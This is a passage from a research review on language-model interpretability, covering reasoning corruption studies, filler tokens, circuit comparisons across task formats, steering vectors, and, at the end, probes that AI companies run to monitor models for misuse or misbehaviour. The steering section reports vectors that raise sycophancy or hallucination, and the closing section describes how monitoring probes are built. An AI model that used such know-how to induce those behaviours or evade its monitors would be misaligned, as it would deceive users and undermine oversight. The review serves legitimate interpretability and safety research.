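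Li and colleagues have better evidence that the flagged steps matter little. Replacing their text with text from elsewhere left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 percentage points higher when the reasoning was cut at a flagged step than at a random one. However, if flagged steps tend to come late, cutting there also keeps more of the useful reasoning.

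### Damaged reasoning and the final answer line

Researchers often replace or damage steps in a chain of reasoning to find out which parts matter. In these corruption studies, they put errors into one part of a written solution, give it to the model and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that the result can depend mostly on where the text states the final answer.

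Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B solved word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Errors in the first or middle third of the solution did not lower accuracy, but errors in the last third lowered it from 97% to 21%. Those errors also changed the solution's final line, which states the answer (e.g. "The answer is 24"). Without that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, so the 76-point drop does not show that the last reasoning steps matter most.

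A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it. In a similar test with correct reasoning and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, and Mistral-7B did so 98% of the time. Larger models followed the wrong line less often, with rates of 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time, compared with 59% when it came last in the same run.

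Some comparisons are harder to interpret. Removing the answer line from Qwen 2.5-7B's solutions lowered its accuracy from 61% to 27% even with nothing damaged, which left less room for damage to lower it further. Some replacement sentences also caused errors, such as answers with the wrong sign. The first problem doesn't affect the 3-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy stayed at 96% without the line.

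These experiments test how a model reads a finished solution. Garcia tested how models write one by letting two Qwen 2.5 models solve problems themselves, stopping them after each step and asking for the answer. After the first step, the 3-billion-parameter model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7-billion-parameter model 4.1%. The smaller model's accuracy across all problems rose from 2% after one step to 27% after three and 56% with the full solution.

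This is consistent with the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found. The small Qwen models solved only about 2% of these problems from the question alone, so there was almost no early answer to find, while DeepSeek-R1 could answer many recall questions immediately. But a model that can answer without a chain may still not compute the answer before writing one. Qwen2.5-7B got 78% of the two-step equations right when asked for the answer alone, yet probes found no finished answer before it wrote a chain. Garcia's test measures only what the model can output, so it would miss a sub-answer that the model has computed but can't yet turn into a final answer.

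### Dots in place of reasoning

A model that answers directly writes down no intermediate results and gets fewer forward passes than one that reasons in writing. Filler tokens separate the effects of these two differences. A row of dots in the prompt between the question and the answer gives the model more positions to compute in, but the dots contain no intermediate results.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Adding dots, numbers in order or letters of the alphabet improved accuracy on several tasks, even though nobody had trained the models to use them this way. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to about 72%. Accuracy on summing two retrieved facts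 rose only from 21% to 24%. Numbers and letters in scrambled order helped less than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

The logit lens showed intermediate values at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 and 6), the first number typically appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved the facts without adding them.

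To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues took the stored information that later tokens read from the dots in one problem and inserted it into another. With 100 dots, the answer expected from this swap rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs in the Mozart-type problems. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, and in 6% of cases for the systems of equations.

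These rates are close to the 8% that Shalev Merin called unclear, but Brauer and colleagues take the change in rank as proof that the dots affect the answer. Both can be right, because a state can influence an answer without determining it. In most cases the model must still get the information it needs from elsewhere, such as the question itself. The influence comes from specific dots. For the first of two added facts, transplanting the states at only the 12 positions where the lens often showed that fact produced 93% of the full change in rank, while the other 41 positions had little effect.

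Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance, by adding up the lens readings over all the dots and ranking the tokens. The intermediate values were among the top two in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When another language model interpreted the 50 highest-ranked tokens, the rate rose to 82–94%. Part of that gain came from related words in the list, such as the names of elements. When only the numbers were kept, the rate for both facts in DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%. The method also shares the limits of the logit lens.

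Brauer and colleagues compared direct answers, filler dots and written reasoning on the same systems of equations in DeepSeek V3. When the model answered directly, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in a single pass, with the early ones in lower layers and the result in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, as in the experiments by Kudo and colleagues. These results suggest that extra positions alone gave the model more room for the same layered computation, while writing the steps changed when it worked out each value. The comparison covers only one task, averaged over 500 problems per format, and Brauer and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the model uses different algorithms.

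## Circuit comparisons across wordings of the same task

The experiments described so far mostly show when a value becomes readable or starts to affect the answer. They show less about whether the same parts of the network compute it in every format. Different neurons could compute a sum in an equation and in a word problem, even if the sum appears at the same layer in both. To test this, researchers find a circuit for each form of a task and compare the circuits.

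Most of these studies change the format of the question, for example from an equation to a story or from text to an image, and keep the answer to a single word or token. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of question format than about the effects of answer format.

### Neurons shared by equations, code and word problems

The strongest evidence for shared components comes from Naganna, Sijan and Kalita's *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). They gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied greatly with the form. The largest model correctly answered 75% of multiplications written as equations, 97% written as code and 65% written as word problems.

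On problems the models solved, however, probes could first read the answer at the same layer for all three forms of the problem. In the largest model, probes at the last token of the prompt first exceeded 50% accuracy at layer 19 of 32. In each of the smaller models, this layer was also the same for all three forms.

Naganna and colleagues then looked for the feed-forward neurons responsible, at the same token and from layer 16 up in the largest model. For each form, they ranked neurons by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another problem. The three rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. The overlap shrank for longer lists, even though longer lists would overlap more by chance, so the forms share their most important neurons and differ more in the less important ones.

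When the researchers kept only the shared neurons and replaced all others in these layers with average activations, the model could still add and subtract almost as well as before. Replacing only the shared neurons severely impaired its performance, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left attention and the lower layers alone in both tests, so the results concern only the last stage of the calculation.

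### Repairing a failed equation

Sometimes a model solves a calculation written as code or as a story but fails when the same calculation is written as an equation. Naganna and colleagues took the shared neurons' activations from the successful run and inserted them into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications.

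They describe three versions of this transplant. Suppose the model solves a word problem that requires adding 30 and 45 but fails on "30 + 45 =".

- In the matched version, the activations come from the word problem about 30 and 45.
- In the mismatched version, they come from a solved problem with other numbers, such as 12 and 26.
- In the random version, the researchers transplant the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

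The random version repaired almost nothing, so the choice of neurons matters. The mismatched version tests whether the numbers matter too. If it also repaired the equation, the transplant would be helping the model with arithmetic in general. If the model answered 38 instead, the neurons would be carrying the other problem's answer. In their discussion, Naganna and colleagues compare the matched version only with the random one.

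They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transplant doesn't establish this, because it probably brings in the finished answer. Many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the result, such as its range or a pattern in its digits. Activations that represent 75 should make the model write 75 whatever went wrong earlier, even if the failed equation relied on other neurons. Disabling the shared neurons in failed runs would be a better test. If the model still gave the same wrong answer, other components must have produced it.

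The transplant shows that the model can use the same neural activity to write the answer to an equation, a program or a story. But the shared neurons don't behave identically in all three forms. Naganna and colleagues classified them by the patterns that activate them, and on average only 31% received exactly the same classification in every form, though the classifications overlapped far more than chance would predict.

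These models have whole-number tokens, and the answer was always one token, so in all three forms the model had to write the whole number at once. Under the minimal computation hypothesis, we would also expect similar late computation here, because the hypothesis predicts a difference when the output changes, and the study did not vary the output.

### Reading the problem and computing the answer

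Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down version of Llama-3-8B could also handle simple worded questions like "The sum of 3 and 4 is", which seems at first to show the opposite. But Naganna and colleagues report that it fails on word problems and code.

The two results are compatible because they concern different stages. In the stripped-down model, only the last token can receive information from other tokens, and only briefly. That can be enough for an equation, because the number and operator tokens already contain most of the relevant information. In a story, the model may have to combine several words to determine that someone is giving apples away. Naganna and colleagues left the lower layers intact, so the model could process each form differently before reaching the neurons they studied.

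A circuit can also fail on a variant because the model has no reliable method for it. The full Llama-3-8B solves only 30% of A − B + C problems, and its stripped-down version did badly on them. The full Llama-3.1-8B solves 98%, and the same stripped-down design kept 97% of its correct answers. Researchers who compare formats with very different accuracies could mistake such a failure for evidence of a second mechanism.

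Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models that accept both text and images, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the same five tasks with the data as either text or an image. One task was to count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. They divided each circuit by position into the components that matter at the data (the picture or list), at the question and at the last token, where the model produces the answer.

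On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. After correcting for chance, the overlap was close to zero at the data, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token. To test whether these differences matter, Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the circuits, using the image circuit's components for text and the text circuit's for images. The circuits worked about as well as before when the swap was at the question or the last token, but much worse when it was at the data.

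So the two forms differed in how the models processed the data. The swap showed that the two sets of components at the question can perform the same function, so their 12% overlap does not establish a second difference there.

Processing at the data tokens differed partly in timing. The image states came to resemble the text states only in later layers, too late for the following tokens to use them fully. Copying the later states back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. Similarly, in the experiment on checking sums, supplying the computed digit at an earlier layer let the model detect the error.

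### 136 pairs of task variants

Rai and colleagues looked for differences more systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the kind of words, and extracted a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on the other variants of the same task. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, they calculated

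shortfall = faithfulness on j of the circuit found on j − faithfulness on j of the circuit found on i

A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. The table shows the results for all 136 pairs.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
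| Naming the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat the seven failures in both directions as the strongest evidence that a model handles variants of one task with different mechanisms. In three of them, the variants differed only in replacing names like Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y", and this change caused failures in both directions in every model tested. Three others involved a list of objects in boxes, with a question about the last box in one variant and an earlier box in the other.

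Some of these failures are mild. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the eighth box had a faithfulness of 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-box circuit. The fourth-box circuit transferred much worse to questions about the eighth box, with a faithfulness of 0.63 compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit.

The 86 one-way failures are harder to interpret, because a circuit can fail on another variant simply by being a poor circuit. For example, the circuit found when Qwen2.5-7B had three boxes to choose from had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit found with eight boxes scored 1.55 on the same prompts. The three-box circuit fell far short on eight boxes, which made this a one-way failure. The simplest explanation is that the method found a better circuit with eight boxes than with three. The allowance for chance doesn't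 cover this, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but kept each circuit fixed.

Addition shows that overlap between circuits can be a poor guide to whether a circuit for one variant works on another. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an overlap of only 0.35 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, and random circuits 0.03. Yet every addition circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on every variant tested, and the one-way failures were shortfalls of only about 0.03.

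This agrees with Naganna and colleagues, but it adds no evidence about other kinds of model. Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama-3.1-8B, because the other two models split most numbers into several tokens or did badly at the task. So all the evidence here for shared arithmetic components in text comes from Llama-3 models that write the answer as one token. It doesn't show what would happen in a digit-token model like Gemma 2 9B, where the search at the equals sign found no neurons for the units.

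### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues directly tested whether different circuits perform different computations. Comparing only the connections in their 75 copying circuits from Pythia models would have suggested that the models had specialized mechanisms for rare words.

Their cross-condition transfer test has three steps:

1. Start with the connections that appear in the circuits for every frequency range.
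2. Add the connections found only for one range, such as rare words.
3. Measure how much accuracy improves on that range and on the others.

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own range and by 73 points on the others, whereas specialized connections should help mainly on their own range. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. In all five models, the gain on the other ranges was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the connections' own range, a ratio Makou and colleagues call transfer efficiency.

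Most of the apparent specialization was noise from the extraction method. When Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction on new prompts from the same frequency range, only 21–27% of the connections in the largest model appeared in all three circuits. The circuits still worked equally well on each other's prompts. If a model has several routes to the same result, small differences between prompts can change which ones the method keeps.

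A test that finds no specialization is convincing only if it would detect specialization when present. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six models, disabling attention heads disrupted copying but not recall, and disabling feed-forward networks did the reverse. These models clearly used different components for the two rules, so they could serve as a positive control. The table compares them with the main experiment.

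| | Rare and common words | Copying and memorized table |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81–97% | −6% |

The method therefore works when the difference is large and the models are small, but it might miss subtler differences in a large language model.

There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to output formats. First, word frequency is a much smaller change than a new answer format, which can alter the number of tokens the model has to write. Second, Makou and colleagues kept or removed each connection at all positions at once, so their test would show no difference if a model used the same connections at the equals sign in one format and three tokens later in another. The minimal computation hypothesis predicts this kind of change in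 position for digit tokens.

Makou and colleagues did find one effect of word frequency. The models' predictions settled after 78–90% of the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common words. Interchangeable circuits can therefore produce an answer at different depths, so a difference in timing between two formats does not by itself show that they use different mechanisms.

### How the comparison method changes the verdict

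The measure of overlap can also make circuits appear to agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

Sheng and Fu first listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The lists had an overlap of 0.67, but this is weak evidence that the two models share much of their mechanism, because the overlap depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose among them in numerical order, so both lists tended to include the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, even though the circuits and scores were unchanged.

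A high overlap can also mean little without a baseline. Two extractions from the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 that random selections of the same size reached at 75% sparsity. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the rules for extraction, scoring and ties, along with a random baseline.

Transfer tests have a similar weakness. Some researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit from one format could then seem to work in another because of connections that were never part of it.

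### What would count as a different mechanism

Together, these studies suggest that showing a model uses different circuits for two formats requires more than low overlap. The two circuits should differ more than circuits repeatedly extracted from the same format do. Each should work well in its own format and fail clearly in the other. Disabling the components specific to one format should reduce performance in that format without reducing it in the other.

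Sheng and Fu ran the last test by disabling the components that the sparse model's circuits used for compound proofs but not for the simple proofs that make them up. Accuracy on the five kinds of compound proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

A circuit that works in two formats also does not prove that the formats share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about boxes. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit from either task alone was almost useless on the other. The mixed circuit mostly combined connections from the two separate ones. A researcher who mixed numeral and word answers in one dataset could likewise find a single faithful circuit and mistake the two mechanisms in it for one.

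### A test for answer formats

None of these studies applies this standard to answer format. The comparison of ratings with yes-or-no verdicts, described earlier, comes closest, but both kinds of answer are short enough for the model to compute in a single forward pass.

A convincing test could use a model that represents each whole number as one token and ask it for 347 + 231 as a numeral or in words. The format instruction should come after "347 + 231", so that the model's states at those tokens are identical in both cases. The model should also be about equally accurate in both formats. Researchers would need separate circuits for each token position, and they would have to measure the effect on the same part of the answer, such as the tens digit, wherever the model writes it. Otherwise they would compare a circuit for 578 with one for the word "five".

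They could then transplant the part of the state that represents the result, just before the answer begins. For example, they could take it from a run that is about to answer 415 + 212 in words and put it into a run that is about to answer 347 + 231 with a numeral. If both formats use the same complete representation of the result, the model should write 627. If the model works out only the hundreds before it starts to answer in words, it might write 678, with the 6 from 627 and the 78 from 578. If it still writes 578, they could conclude that the numeral format doesn't use the transplanted state, but only after showing that the same transplant works between two runs in the same format.

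## Steering experiments across formats

Researchers have run similar transplants using relations between words, such as opposites, instead of sums. They take a vector from a model working in one format, add it to the model's state when it works in another, and check whether the answer changes as intended.

### Building a function vector

Many of these experiments use function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector captures the task that a model infers from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", for instance, the model should write "dirty". *Causality ≠ Invariance* builds the vector for opposites in four steps:

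1. Run the model on many such prompts and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Scramble the examples so that they no longer show a relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. Run the model on the scrambled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the right answer gains.
4. Rank the heads by this gain and add up the average outputs of the top few.

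The score in step 3 is

effect of head a = P(y | scrambled prompt, a's output replaced) − P(y | scrambled prompt)

where y is the right answer. The ranking uses the mean effect over all prompts, relations and formats. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple α of the vector v to the state h at the last token, in one layer:

h ← h + αv

Several values of α and numbers of heads were tested on prompts about opposites, and the best combination was kept for each model. The resulting vectors were built from one to five heads, with an α of 10 or 15.

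### Seven relations in three formats

The study covered seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

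Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors' direction depended more on format than on the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

The researchers built a second kind of vector from heads that respond to the relation in every format. For each head, they compared its outputs on all of the roughly 551,000 pairs of prompts. A head scored high if its outputs were more alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They then added up the outputs of the top-scoring heads to get a concept vector.

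The highest-ranked heads were mostly different in the two rankings. The top fives had no heads in common in any model, and the top twenties shared between zero and four. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top hundreds shared 28, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Concept vectors cluster by relation partly because the heads were chosen for that property, so the steering tests are better evidence that the vectors capture the relation.

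### The opposite of "salty"

In the steering tests, each prompt mixed examples of two tasks. It might contain three pairs of opposites, then two translations from English into French, and end with "salty →". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points.

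| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the French function vector transferred both the relation and the language. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts also pushed the output toward French translations, almost as strongly as those from French prompts. These vectors seem to encode something like "answer in a foreign language".

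The multiple-choice function vector lost the relation and promoted the bracket that comes before an option letter. Having to answer with a letter doesn't fully explain this, because the function vectors still clustered with the other multiple-choice vectors when the researchers changed the prompts so that the model had to write the chosen word. Another reason may be that the heads in function vectors are especially sensitive to whether the model has to pick an answer from the prompt or come up with one, which the same researchers found in an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025).

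The "salty" example is a single word from the relation the researchers used to choose the steering strength, but across the models, concept vectors from different formats led to more similar predictions than function vectors did. In a Spanish test, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish opposites, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), which suggests that the prompt still determines the output language.

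Function vectors steered the model more strongly than concept vectors when the source and target formats matched. They could also make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt, where concept vectors had almost no effect.

### Does the model use the concept heads?

The model may form an abstract concept and then answer without using it, or the concept heads may contribute in a way that the ranking by causal effect does not capture.

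The ranking might have missed concept heads because the researchers copied head outputs only between prompts in the same format. To check this, they copied outputs from each format into scrambled prompts in the other two, using Llama 3.1 70B. No concept head ranked in the top five for any of the six combinations.

In the four combinations where the target was open-ended, three or four of the top five heads were function heads. The strongest head raised the right answer's probability by 12 to 41 percentage points. When the target was multiple choice, no head had an effect above 2 points, so those two combinations provide little evidence about which heads matter.

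In the same check, copying a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the right answer's probability by up to 23 percentage points, so function heads can pass on something useful between formats even when their outputs point in nearly perpendicular directions. This effect may not have appeared in the steering experiments because they added the vector at ten times its natural size, including the part that promotes the bracket.

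The check can't rule out that the model uses the concept heads. It starts from prompts whose examples show no relation, where concept vectors have the least effect, and tests whether one concept head can restore the missing task. It doesn't test whether the model needs these heads when the task is clear.

The researchers suggest that concept heads might recognize the relation while function heads carry it out, or that concept heads might act as an independent backup. The two sets lie at similar depths, so one has little opportunity to pass its result to the other. Disabling the concept heads in ordinary prompts, with and without the function heads, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the concept heads are a backup, disabling them should matter mainly when the function heads are disabled too.

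Steering with concept vectors shows that later layers can respond to the signal, but the researchers amplified it to ten or fifteen times its natural strength. Without amplification, it may affect those layers much less.

In the earlier study, Opiełka and colleagues found that the concept vector could represent the correct concept even when the model's answer was wrong. This isn't strong evidence that the model ignores the vector, because a model can correctly identify the task as giving an opposite and still fail to produce the right word. They also found no format-independent code for "previous" and "next", but the prompts for these concepts ranged from naming the day before Tuesday to finding the letter just before a star in a row of symbols. These tasks may be too different to count as one concept.

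### Changing only how the prompt states the task

Multiple choice changes both the question and the kind of answer. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) kept the answer the same and varied how the prompt conveyed the task. One prompt gave examples of countries and their capitals, and another gave the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". Both ended with Egypt, and the correct answer was Cairo.

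In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without instructions or examples. But they came mostly from different heads than function vectors from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from stronger steering.

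In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that vectors transferred much better when only the wording changed. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf wrote eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested each vector on the task's other seven templates. This gave 4,032 template pairs across six models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 points for plurals, past tenses and opposites. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for translation into Spanish.

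Steering was easier here than in the "salty" test because every template named its task, so the vector didn't have to supply the relation. Nadaf made each vector by subtracting the model's average state without examples from its average state with 15 examples. The vector could therefore partly encode "answer with one word, as in the examples", which would help in any template. Nadaf also reported the best accuracy over all layers and strengths.

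The cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted whether steering would transfer, explaining at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained. Nadaf also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour. The low cosines in *Causality ≠ Invariance* are therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the failure of steering with vectors from multiple-choice prompts.

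### Behaviour vectors learned from option letters

Researchers also use steering to change broader behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. Contrastive activation addition, a popular method from 2023, uses training questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour. The model reads each question once with "(A)" and once with "(B)" as the answer, and the steering vector is the average difference between its states at the two letters. Because a single letter shows very little of the behaviour, the vector could capture the letter instead.

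Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a three-way version of the task in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* Four models classified behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Gao and colleagues built vectors from one label to another, such as from taboo to expected, using the models' states just before the answer in prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

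They then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. When A now means expected, for example, a vector from taboo to expected should favour A if it encodes the meaning and C if it encodes the old letter. Across the five possible reassignments, the old letter's log-probability lead grew by 3.00 to 4.13. The lead of the letter that now had the intended meaning changed by −0.97 to 2.18. It grew clearly in only two cases, and in both, one label had kept its letter.

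Gao and colleagues isolated the part of the vector that lies along the directions that most affect the choice between letters. This part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the old letters, while the rest produced 1.0%. The effect also shrank with other symbols, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and to 0.32 with 1, 2 and 3.

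There were two exceptions to this pattern. When Gao and colleagues also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter. The four models taken together also did so on a task of judging actions as bad, ok or good. Layer depth may explain the second exception, because the researchers steered three of the models at earlier layers than in the main task, where the vectors followed the old letters more than the meaning only at later layers.

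A simple remedy is to extract one vector under each of the six letter assignments and average them. This reduced letter-following in all four models, and Llama and Gemma switched to following the meaning. The averaged vector had a weaker effect under the original assignment, but a stronger one when the model answered with the label words. Balancing the letters may still leave some unreliability. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Tan and colleagues traced some of the unreliability of these vectors to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, even with balanced training data.

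Labels written as words can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures. If most failures have the same correct label, such a vector will capture a preference for a label as well as any difference in reasoning.

### From option letters to free text

Two studies from 2026 tested whether vectors learned from option letters also change what models write. Gao and colleagues reproduced published vectors for three behaviours in Llama-2 7B and 13B, and three language models rated the replies from 0 to 10. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose vectors for four models using two-option questions, then applied them unchanged to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour. Another language model rated these replies from 0 to 4.

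| Behaviour | Gao and colleagues, multiple choice | Gao and colleagues, free text | Raj, free text: steered away / unsteered / steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 | 2.08 / 1.86 / 2.08 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 | 2.25 / 2.62 / 2.51 |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 | 1.35 / 2.29 / 2.77 |

Only sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose in free text in both studies. Gao and colleagues report averages over two models that differed greatly. In free text, hallucination rose clearly only in the larger model and sycophancy only in the smaller one. The hallucination and refusal vectors had clear effects in multiple choice in both models, but only one of these four cases also showed a clear effect in free text. Testing only with multiple choice would also have missed the smaller model's increase in sycophancy.

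When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the published vectors for hallucination and refusal kept 94–110% of their effect, so they followed the content of the options rather than their letters. Letter-following therefore doesn't explain why refusal failed to transfer. A vector can apparently make a model choose an option that describes a refusal without making it refuse when it writes its own reply.

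Raj's hallucination result looks more like general disruption than control, since steering in either direction raised the score slightly. Raj excluded some steered replies from Llama 3.1 because they never ended. Raj also limited steering strength so that accuracy on three general benchmarks would fall by no more than about 3 points. Stronger steering might have transferred better but done more damage to the model's other abilities.

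Vectors learned from full-text answers can steer free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) removed the options from the questions and built vectors from complete answers. It reports that the method that worked best in multiple choice, a simple average difference, also worked best on most of the open-ended datasets.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also built vectors from full replies. A measure of how well a vector separates its training examples helped them find good layers for steering in both multiple choice and free text. A related measure could also predict which individual multiple-choice examples steering would change, at least for behaviours with well-separated examples, but its predictions were unreliable in free text.

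Training on full text doesn't guarantee transfer either. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering transferred to a new task only to the extent that the model could express the trait naturally in that task.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation for why steering fails or reverses. They propose that the steering vectors reflect how probable the model finds each answer, and that adding one favours whichever answer was already more probable. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favour correct answers did so when the correct answer was already more probable, but favoured the wrong answer when that one was.

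If this is generally true, a change of format could reverse a vector's effect by changing which answer the model favours before steering. Yu and colleagues tested steering on fixed sets of answers, so the idea remains untested for free text. Raj's results offer it little support, because steering increased only sycophancy even though unsteered replies scored higher for refusal. But Raj rated each behaviour on a different scale, so the higher refusal score doesn't necessarily mean the models were more inclined to refuse.

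## Audits of monitoring probes on changed formats

Developers can also use directions in a model's internal state to monitor the model rather than steer it. AI companies run probes on their models in real time to catch misuse or bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a reviewer model, an investigative agent and human staff.

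Probes are attractive because they read states the model has already computed, so they need little extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no compute. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes as a first filter before larger classifiers.

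### How a probe becomes a monitor

Developers collect labelled examples, choose which layer and tokens to read, train the probe, and set a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. They then run the probe on whatever users and models write, which can look quite different from the examples.

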